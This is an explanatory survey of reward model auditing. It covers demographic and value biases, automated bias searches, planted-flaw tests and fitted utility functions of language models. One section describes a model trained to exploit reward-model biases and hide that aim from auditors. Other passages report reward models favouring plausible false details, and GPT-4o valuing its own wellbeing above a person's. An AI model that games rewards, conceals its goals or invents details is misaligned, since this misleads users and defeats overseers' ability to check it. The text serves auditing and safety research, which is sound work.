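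The scan also found very low scores for some words that name groups of people. Christian and colleagues compared the rewards with human judgements from a website where users choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, the users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training is the cause, because names of groups often appear in offensive answers that annotators rejected. In a search over longer answers, "Jews" appeared among the lowest-scoring replies for both the greatest and the worst thing ever, which suggests a penalty on the word itself.

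If a group's name gets a low score in such a scan, the auditor should compare it with the scores of other groups' names, including those of majorities, because any group's name is an odd reply to "What is the greatest thing ever?" The names should also be about equally common, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give common words higher scores. For some models and prompts, this remained true after they accounted for how positive the words were.

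In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. They used a word list from psychology that distinguishes agency (the pursuit of individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") from communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends"). They gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43.

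The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models both favoured communion words over agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models, and 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based ones.

To find the source, the researchers examined the language models that developers turn into these reward models. They calculated how probable each word was as a reply and found the same split in both the instruction-trained and original pretrained versions, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model.

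They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As with DPO, the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward, but very rare tokens can have enormous ratios even though neither model would ever write them. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of only 0.0000035. A word that rises from 10% to 30% has a log ratio of 1.1 and a score of 0.22. For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

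The researchers then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more data made the gap smaller, but mitigating it took about 100,000 preferences or more. With that amount, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both of the others. Two published reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this term may also have preserved the base model's values.

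The concern is that the annotators didn't choose whether the reward model ranks agency or communion higher. Neither value is wrong, so it would be difficult to call either ranking an error. But two developers could use the same labels and procedure and end up rewarding different values because they started from different base models. A developer who changes the base model should therefore repeat the value tests even if the preference data stay the same.

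### From scores to images

These text studies measured scores but did not train a policy, so they do not show how much of the bias would reach users. Work on image generators offers more direct evidence. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, audited widely used image reward models, which take a text prompt and an image and score the image's quality, its match to the prompt, or both.

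The image generators that Magid and colleagues tested turn random noise into a picture. The researchers left the generator unchanged and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward. They first searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". The prompt mentioned neither race nor gender, so a neutral measure of quality would give no reason to change either.

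Optimising images for reward still often changed the race of the person shown. With the reward model HPS, 89% of images that initially showed a non-White person showed a White person after optimisation. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, a general model that measures how well an image matches a text. Images of White people almost always remained White. When the researchers minimised the reward instead, images of non-White people mostly stayed non-White.

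A separate experiment used prompts that stated the subject's race and gender. Optimisation with PickScore, another reward model, raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

The researchers also scored matched images directly. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". This helps explain why optimisation moved towards White faces whatever the prompt. For occupations, score differences between male and female faces followed the proportions of men and women in US employment statistics.

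The audit shows that bias in a reward can change outputs, but the exact percentages are less certain because CLIP, one of the audited models, also supplied the racial labels, so its errors could affect the results. Rewards can also be used to train a generator rather than to adjust its noise, and *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that optimising a generator against CLIP-based rewards can likewise narrow the range of people it depicts.

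Raters are another source of bias in image reward models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people tend to prefer images with attractive faces and that reward models inherit this preference. More labels from the same kinds of rater would reinforce this bias, whereas more labels reduced bias in the experiments with Llama and Gemma.

### What equal treatment should mean

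The studies define equal treatment differently, so a reward model can satisfy one definition and fail another. Song and colleagues require equal average rewards. In the accuracy test by Mire and colleagues, a reward model must identify the preferred answer equally well in both dialects. Elle measures agreement with each group's opinions.

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, ask for comments on their writing. Two answers make the same points, one bluntly and one gently. In group A, 80% of people prefer the blunt answer, compared with 40% in group B. A reward model without group labels learns from the pooled choices, 60% of which favour the blunt answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives the blunt answer a reward 0.41 higher than the gentle one for everyone. The table compares this with two alternatives.

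| Reward model | Lead of the blunt answer in A | Lead of the blunt answer in B | Choices predicted in A | Choices predicted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 0.41 | 0.41 | 80% | 40% |
| A separate reward for each group | 1.39 | −0.41 | 80% | 60% |
| Separate rewards with equal accuracy | 1.39 on two-thirds of prompts, −1.39 on the rest | −0.41 | 60% | 60% |

The single reward gives the same answer the same score whoever asks, but it correctly predicts group A's choices twice as often as group B's. Separate rewards reproduce the split of opinion in each group exactly and predict as many choices as possible in both. Accuracy still differs between the groups because the members of group B agree with each other less. The only way to equalise accuracy is to make the reward model worse for group A, which does not help group B. Requiring equal average rewards would not help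 a developer choose between the three options, because the developer could equalise the averages in any row by adding a constant to one group's scores.

The appropriate definition depends on the question. If a prompt has a correct or safe answer, it is reasonable to require equal accuracy across groups, because the user's dialect doesn't change what is correct. If accuracy is lower for one group, the remedy is to raise it, not to lower accuracy for the other. For stereotypes, the auditor can usually require equal scores for two texts that differ only in the group they mention. Agreement with a group's own preferences suits matters of taste, such as tone. On factual questions, it would reward the model for telling people what their group already believes, which is a form of sycophancy.

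Auditors sometimes need to ask the affected group what it wants. Mire and colleagues found that reward models favour mainstream English in replies to African American Language (AAL). But they also cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English, so it isn't obvious that reward models should favour replies in the user's dialect.

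### Telling the reward model who the user is

Separate rewards require some information about the user. The easiest way to supply it is to add a description to the prompt. Elle tested three kinds of description: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question and answer about the person's background. The descriptions covered 12 traits and 180 groups.

Most reward models matched a group's opinions better without a description of the group in the prompt than with one. The differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. Elle also repeated the StereoSet test on five of the reward models. With the descriptions, two became more likely to reward stereotyped text, one became less likely, and two changed little. Adding a demographic label to the prompt therefore does not reliably correct bias, and it can introduce the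 stereotypes that an auditor wants to remove.

Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and the developers of these reward models had not trained them to use such descriptions. The result is therefore not evidence against reward models that learn from a user's own choices, such as those that give each annotator personal weights on a set of shared scoring functions. Those models could also avoid errors caused by group labels. In the example above, 40% of group B prefer the blunt answer, and a reward based only on group membership would be wrong for that 40%.

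Benchmarks such as *Personalized RewardBench* test whether a reward model can use a person's history, but a higher average accuracy doesn't establish that every group gains. An average improvement of 6 percentage points could be 12 points for one group and none for another of the same size. The auditor should therefore report each group's accuracy under three conditions: with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a randomly chosen other user. If accuracy is 70% without a profile, 76% with the user's own and 75% with somebody else's, only one of the six points comes from information about that user.

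## Searching for biases nobody has named

A matched pair can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. A reward model could pass every test for length, hedging, flattery and dialect and still favour a feature nobody has tested. Lists of known biases also go out of date. Fein and colleagues found that after developers trained out the familiar preference for long answers, a penalty on long answers took its place.

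Wang and colleagues therefore automated the choice of which biases to test for, as well as the tests themselves. Their method uses language models to propose features, tests each feature with matched pairs, and refines the most promising ones. They ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

### How the search works

The search covers one kind of request at a time. The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice, Python debugging and opinions on political figures, and language models wrote the user prompts for each. They chose narrow topics because some preferences, such as a preference for lists in how-to guides, disappear in a broad mixture of prompts. The table shows the bias strength (the average difference in reward) of seven formatting features on 512 varied prompts and on 64 requests for how-to guides.

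| Feature | Varied prompts | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Opening such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

For each topic, six open language models answer the prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then receives several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that might explain the order. Wang and colleagues did not tell this language model that they were looking for biases in reward models, because it might have repeated biases it had read about. They also reversed the scores so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst, which encouraged the language model to look for faults in them.

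After merging similar proposed features, the search tests each one. GPT-5-mini rewrites sampled answers to add the feature, and the reward model scores both versions. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also chooses between them. The judge win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature. The search looks for features with a high bias strength and a low judge win rate, and gives priority to those that no other feature beats on both.

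A language model then writes four variations of each survivor, and the next round tests both on a new sample of prompts. Each round keeps only 16 candidates, or 10 in the last round, but the filter on bias strength removes at most the lowest 40%. A feature that slightly lowers the reward can therefore survive if the judge strongly disfavors it, and the language model can later write a variation of it that raises the reward.

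After the last round, the researchers validated the remaining candidates on held-out prompts, using rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A candidate passed if the reward model significantly favoured it and the judge significantly disfavoured it, after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers then removed duplicates and any features they did not themselves consider undesirable.

### The triple-space bias

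The search's strangest finding came from the topic of political opinions. One sampled answer happened to contain a typing error, the language model proposed typing errors as a feature, and three rounds of variation followed.

| Round | Feature | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
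| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features with positive bias strength would have dropped this line of search at the start. On the final test, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 points with the three rewriters, while the judge preferred the spaced version in only 2% of pairs. None of the ordinary sampled answers had triple spaces, so comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers could not have revealed the bias.

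Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The bias strength ranged from +2.37, for users who wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed, to −3.68, for requests to draft a workplace email. It was positive in 13 topics and negative in 7. The unweighted average over the 20 topics was 0.07, so even an auditor who had thought of triple spaces could have missed the bias by testing a mixture of prompts.

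### What reached the final test

The final test covered 17 candidates from seven topics. Ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge, which required an effect with at least two of the three rewriters at a threshold of 0.01 after correcting for 17 tests. The table shows some candidates that passed and some that failed.

| Feature added | Topic | Bias strength with each rewriter | Judge win rate | Significant for |
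|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited quotation from an official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 8–18% | Both |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 11–12% | Both |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 17–26% | Both |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50% | Reward model only |
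| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 18–33% | Judge only |

If only the first rewriter had been used, long bullet points would have looked like the strongest bias, but the other two showed little effect. The first rewriter probably changed something else as well.

"Hope this helps!" failed because the judge showed no preference for or against it. A developer might still want to correct the reward model's preference for the phrase, since at a β of 0.1 an advantage of 0.9 points multiplies the odds of an answer by about 8,000.

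Whether the mental health suggestion is a fault is debatable, because some users would find it patronising and others considerate. Wang and colleagues checked the candidates themselves but did not collect votes from other people, so the evidence that people dislike these features comes mainly from one judge model.

A feature on the final list can also be a special case of a broader one. The uncited quotations led the researchers to write a more general feature by hand: specific, plausible but false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer in only 15.6% of pairs. The rewriters had instructions not to turn refusals into compliant answers, or the reverse, so a general penalty for refusals is unlikely to explain the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards like this may help explain why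 RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

To save money, the researchers compared each original answer with a single rewrite. They did not use the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues used to cancel unintended changes, so some of those changes may still affect the estimates.

### Does refining the candidates help?

A simpler search would propose many features at once, test them all and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared this with searches of three and five rounds, allowing each search 320 candidates. They scored each search by the strength and variety of its findings, giving less credit to a feature that resembled a stronger one. For example, two features with strengths of 2 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 would count as 2 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.3. The five-round search did best and the single round worst. However, they ran each version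 only once, and only six topics produced any validated features, so the advantage of more rounds is plausible but not firmly established.

Another option is to train the model that proposes features. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give a language model two answers and ask why one scored higher. They test each explanation by adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in DPO training, and the trained explainer can then propose features for new pairs without further tests.

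Across three reward models, 38 to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o. If rewrites moved the reward up or down at random, about 25% would pass. Even the best explainer's proposals therefore need testing before anyone treats them as biases.

### Regression and guided failures

Auditors can also look for patterns in existing answers, without rewriting them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted the regression

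reward = prompt effect + sum of the coefficients of the features present + error.

Each coefficient estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. The researchers compared a small reward model before and after training that included these pairs. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, the regression predicts that a harmless, eloquent answer will score 2.90 points higher than an otherwise identical answer that is harmful and plain.

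In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Some of these disagreements may be due to doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times.

Regression gives a quick overview of many features in ordinary text, but somebody has to choose the features first. It also can't estimate a coefficient for a feature that never appears in the data, such as triple spaces. Because nobody has changed the features one at a time, a feature's coefficient can include the effect of an unlabelled property that tends to occur with it.

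Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for wrongly scored answers without a list of features. They start with a language model that tends to write the kind of answer people prefer. At each step, they choose one of its most likely next tokens that gives the text so far a low reward, with an added term to keep the writing fluent. The finished answer should be good but score badly. To find bad answers with high scores, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the reward.

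Suppose a good answer scores 1.5 and a bad one 0.5. If the method produces another good answer that scores −0.3, the reward model ranks that good answer below the bad one. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check that the new answers still belonged to the intended class. On two safety datasets, their method found wrongly scored good answers more effectively than random changes or prompts based on known attributes. Those simpler methods also worked for finding wrongly scored bad answers.

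They then retrained the reward model with failures generated from 5% of its training pairs. It became more robust to changes such as misspelling and repetition, but its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, so a repair like this needs its own validation. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method finds failures without explaining them. An auditor could ask a language model what the failures have in common and then test its suggestions with matched pairs.

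### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

None of these methods reveals how many biases it missed. Researchers can estimate that by planting a known flaw and seeing whether the auditor finds it.

Wang and colleagues planted preferences for lists, section headers and openings such as "Sure". They raised the reward whenever the planted feature appeared, lowered the simulated judge's score by the same amount, and added random noise to both. The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the preference. Its proposals may partly have been guesses, since these features are common in chat assistants' answers. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature. Each condition had only ten trials, and the test covered the first proposals, not the later rounds.

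Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a harder exercise in which the flaw was in the policy. It trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and hide this, then had four human teams investigate the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward model biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited the biases, but left out five of them. The model began to exploit those five more often too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it to resist questions about this aim.

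Before that final stage, an automated interviewer often got the model to mention the biases. Afterwards, it almost never did, even when it knew the secret. Two indirect methods also failed: asking the model to write the user's next message, and asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original exercise, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Even at 1.2%, 100 independent samples have a 70% chance of including at least one revealing answer, but an auditor still has to recognise it.

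Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the network's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into features, and found one feature that became active as the model exploited various biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team that did not.

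### When a search finds nothing

The triple-space results show how a search can miss a bias. Wang and colleagues' search returned nothing for 13 of the 20 topics. They later tested the reward model and found that it favoured triple spaces in five of those 13, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

A clean result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any bias that existed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a reward model has a certain kind of bias. If the search would find such a bias 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the search would find the bias only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%.

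Auditors can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws, but small tests leave it uncertain. Finding 9 of 10 planted flaws is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The rate also applies only to flaws similar to the planted ones. Finding a planted preference for lists is weak evidence that an audit would find a preference for subtly false details.

The search discards any feature that the judge rates favourably, so it can't find a bias that the judge shares. Wang and colleagues also discouraged proposals that would require major rewriting, which makes the search less suited to finding faults that run through a whole argument. Based on the preferences they planted, they conclude that they probably did not miss any obvious and widespread bias, but they do not claim to have found every bias.

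## Measuring the utility function behind a model's choices

Auditors often can't inspect the reward model behind a commercial assistant, but they can fit a utility function to the assistant's choices between outcomes, such as a new law or a life saved. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to argue that language models have coherent value systems, some of which rank lives in one country far above lives in another. Later experiments confirmed that such choices are mostly consistent, but found that the fitted utilities can fail to predict what a model does.

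### Fitting a utility to each outcome

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two of these as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as the answer. Models sometimes favour one letter, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model chooses outcome x over outcome y in 7 of 10 answers, the estimated probability that it prefers x is 70%.

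A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. To save queries, the procedure starts with a random selection of pairs and fits provisional utilities. It then queries pairs of outcomes that have similar provisional utilities and few comparisons so far.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry that treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve:

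U(x) ~ Normal(μ(x), σ²(x)).

Here μ(x) is the outcome's average utility and σ²(x) is its variance. The draws are independent, so the difference between two utilities also follows a bell curve, and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, x should win 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, x should win only 69% of the time.

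With an average and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, the formula has about 1,000 adjustable numbers and could partly fit noise. The researchers therefore tested it on pairs not used for fitting, and measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher average. Across 23 language models, accuracy rose with scale. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

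### Exchange rates

A utility function can also show how many units of one good a model treats as equal to a unit of another. Mazeika and colleagues elicited utilities for different quantities of each good, such as 10 or 100 lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to them:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The intercept b is the utility of one unit, because ln 1 is zero. The slope a measures how strongly utility responds to quantity. On this curve, going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

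To find how many units of B match a given number of units of A, set the two utilities equal:

a_A ln N_A + b_A = a_B ln N_B + b_B, so N_B = exp((a_A ln N_A + b_A − b_B) / a_B).

When both goods have the same slope, this simplifies to

N_B / N_A = exp((b_A − b_B) / a).

Suppose that a is 1 for both goods and that b is 0.7 higher for A. One unit of A is then worth exp(0.7), or about 2.0, units of B. If the 0.7 gap is off by up to 0.3 in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.7. The table shows the rates for the same gap and error at other slopes.

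| Slope a | Units of B per unit of A | If the gap is wrong by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 to 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 7.4 to 148 |

A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between the goods or from a weak response to quantity. An auditor should report the slope as well as the rate.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between A and B changes with the quantity. In an example where A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of 0.8, one unit of A is worth 2.4 units of B, but 100 units of A are worth about 760 units of B, or 7.6 units of B per unit of A.

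The exchange rates that drew the most attention were those Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It would also trade about 10 Christian lives for the life of one atheist, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These findings cover one model from that time and don't establish what later models would choose.

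"Trade" is also a strong word for what happened. GPT-4o answered many short questions about which state of the world it preferred, and the rate was calculated from two fitted curves. The model never gave up any lives, even in a simulation.

### Evidence that the utilities are more than answers

Mazeika and colleagues give several reasons to take the fitted utilities seriously. In larger models, the utility of a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. A linear model could also predict the utilities from the network's internal activity. In the test closest to one of behaviour, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences persist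 when the model gives an open answer instead of choosing between two options, but the answer is still a statement about a hypothetical case.

The researchers also varied the language, punctuation, option labels and phrasing of the questions, and placed some of them after long software engineering logs. GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence for any particular exchange rate. The utilities ranged from about −3 to 3, so one country's utility could shift by 0.3 without changing the correlation much. At a slope of 1, that shift would change the country's exchange rates by about 35%.

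A larger change in wording had a larger effect. The original questions leave out what happens to the people in the option that the model rejects, so a model may simply choose the more welcome of two pieces of news, without assuming that anyone else dies. One reader informally reran the experiment with the published code, adding that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of Nigeria, Japan and the United States did not change.

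The longer wording may describe different states of the world, in which case the utilities need not match. The original rate then doesn't measure the value of a life considered on its own, though most readers would think it does. The rerun suggests that the direction of the preference is more robust than its size. It covered only GPT-4o and its smaller version, and nobody appears to have repeated it systematically.

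Forced choices are also a problem because a model with no preference must still pick a letter. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A whichever of the two was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the same letter expresses indifference, and found that pooling the two orders improved the fit on held-out choices.

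This explains the example well, but a strong habit of picking A could also hide a weak preference, since the pooled result would be 50% either way. An explicit "no preference" option would help to separate the two cases. Whether to offer one matters, because work on language models' cultural preferences has found that adding a neutral option to a rating scale can produce very different results.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

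People usually work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, across religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 0.944 over the 28 combinations of model and area, and the lowest was 0.889.

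Some of those pairs were easy because, in three of the areas, each outcome stated how many people or animals would be saved, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. The policy outcomes had no such numbers, but mean accuracy on them was still 0.921.

The rankings also differed from the one reported for GPT-4o. Two of the seven models ranked saving one artificial intelligence among the three lowest outcomes in the animal set, alongside saving a cockroach. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the question was about survival rather than wellbeing, but it is a reason not to treat one model's preferences as typical.

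For the main test, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models then compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

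The researchers also ran comparisons to check that the models could do better or worse on these tasks and that the judges would notice the difference. The table gives the share of decided comparisons won by the version named first.

| Versions compared | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort, no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
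| "You are a world-class [essayist]", "You are a skilled [essayist]" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

An appeal for effort significantly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while tying success to a preferred outcome did so in none. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays reliably helped. The work was also no better when success would fund a highly ranked outcome than when it would fund a children's hospital, the cause in the effort test.

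This is strong evidence against a large incentive effect in these tasks. The interval includes win rates of up to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. The result for harmful outcomes also shows that a model can respond to what its work would fund, even though its own ranking of ordinary outcomes made no detectable difference.

The experiment measured only effort, but preferences can affect behaviour in other ways. A model might write equally good essays for every cause and still favour one country when a user asks where to donate. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a biased ranking just because it doesn't affect the model's effort.

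*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard questionnaires with those inferred from play in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to environmental outcomes in the questionnaires than in the games. The difference was substantial for environmental outcomes, which every model weighted highly in the questionnaire. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire alone would have expected the models to play more considerately than they did.

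### One ordering or several

Using a single utility function also means assuming that a model's inconsistent answers are noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people a runaway car might kill, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life.

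Their test uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually prefers i to j and j to k, it should prefer i to k at least as often as it does in either of the other two comparisons:

P(i over k) ≥ max(P(i over j), P(j over k)).

If a model prefers i to j 60% of the time and j to k 70% of the time, it should prefer i to k at least 70% of the time. Violations of this rule were too large for a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every item to explain, and they remained when the researchers held the prompt and option order fixed.

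The test doesn't rule out the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. For example, three outcomes could have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The top outcome would beat the middle one 63% of the time and the middle one would beat the bottom one 92% of the time, but the top one would beat the bottom one only 74% of the time. These percentages violate the inequality even though there is only one ranking.

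A true cycle is harder to explain. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unless this was sampling error, no Thurstonian model can fit all three preferences, because in such a model the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

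Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent in itself:

P(i over j) = Σ π_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × logistic(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

The sum runs over the rankings k. The weight π_k is the chance that ranking k governs an answer, α_k is the chance of a random pick under that ranking, and θ_ik is the score ranking k gives item i. Just three equally likely rankings can produce cyclic preferences. If the rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, the model will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

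The mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, but not every model needed a mixture. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. GPT-OSS 20B needed about four for the dilemmas and two for each of the other sets. Some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer, so extra rankings can reflect different guesses or rules of thumb rather than different values.

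A single fitted utility function can hide bias from an audit because opposite rankings cancel out. Suppose half of a model's answers value A at twice B, and the other half value B at twice A. The fitted function would put the exchange rate near 1 and suggest that the model is neutral, even though each answer a user receives favours one over the other.

### Asking for values in dollars

Auditors could avoid some of these difficulties by asking a model directly for a number, such as how much an item is worth to somebody. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined whether such numbers agree with each other. They gave six language models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. The judgments are therefore estimates of a user's values, not expressions of the model's own.

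One kind of question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Another showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. If both kinds of answer come from one utility in dollars, then

required change = (value of second − price of second) − (value of first − price of first).

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $250 and up to $380 for another listed at $300. The first flight offers a surplus of $50 and the second a surplus of $80, so the second could cost $30 more before the user became indifferent between them. If the model's answer is instead that the second flight must become $10 cheaper to reach indifference, the two results differ by $40 and imply opposite choices.

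Ford and colleagues looked for the utility function that best fit all the average answers at once. Large discrepancies remained, especially between the two kinds of question. Repeating the questions reduces random variation, but it can't remove a difference between averages. Two developers who fit the same user's utility from different kinds of question may therefore recommend different flights.

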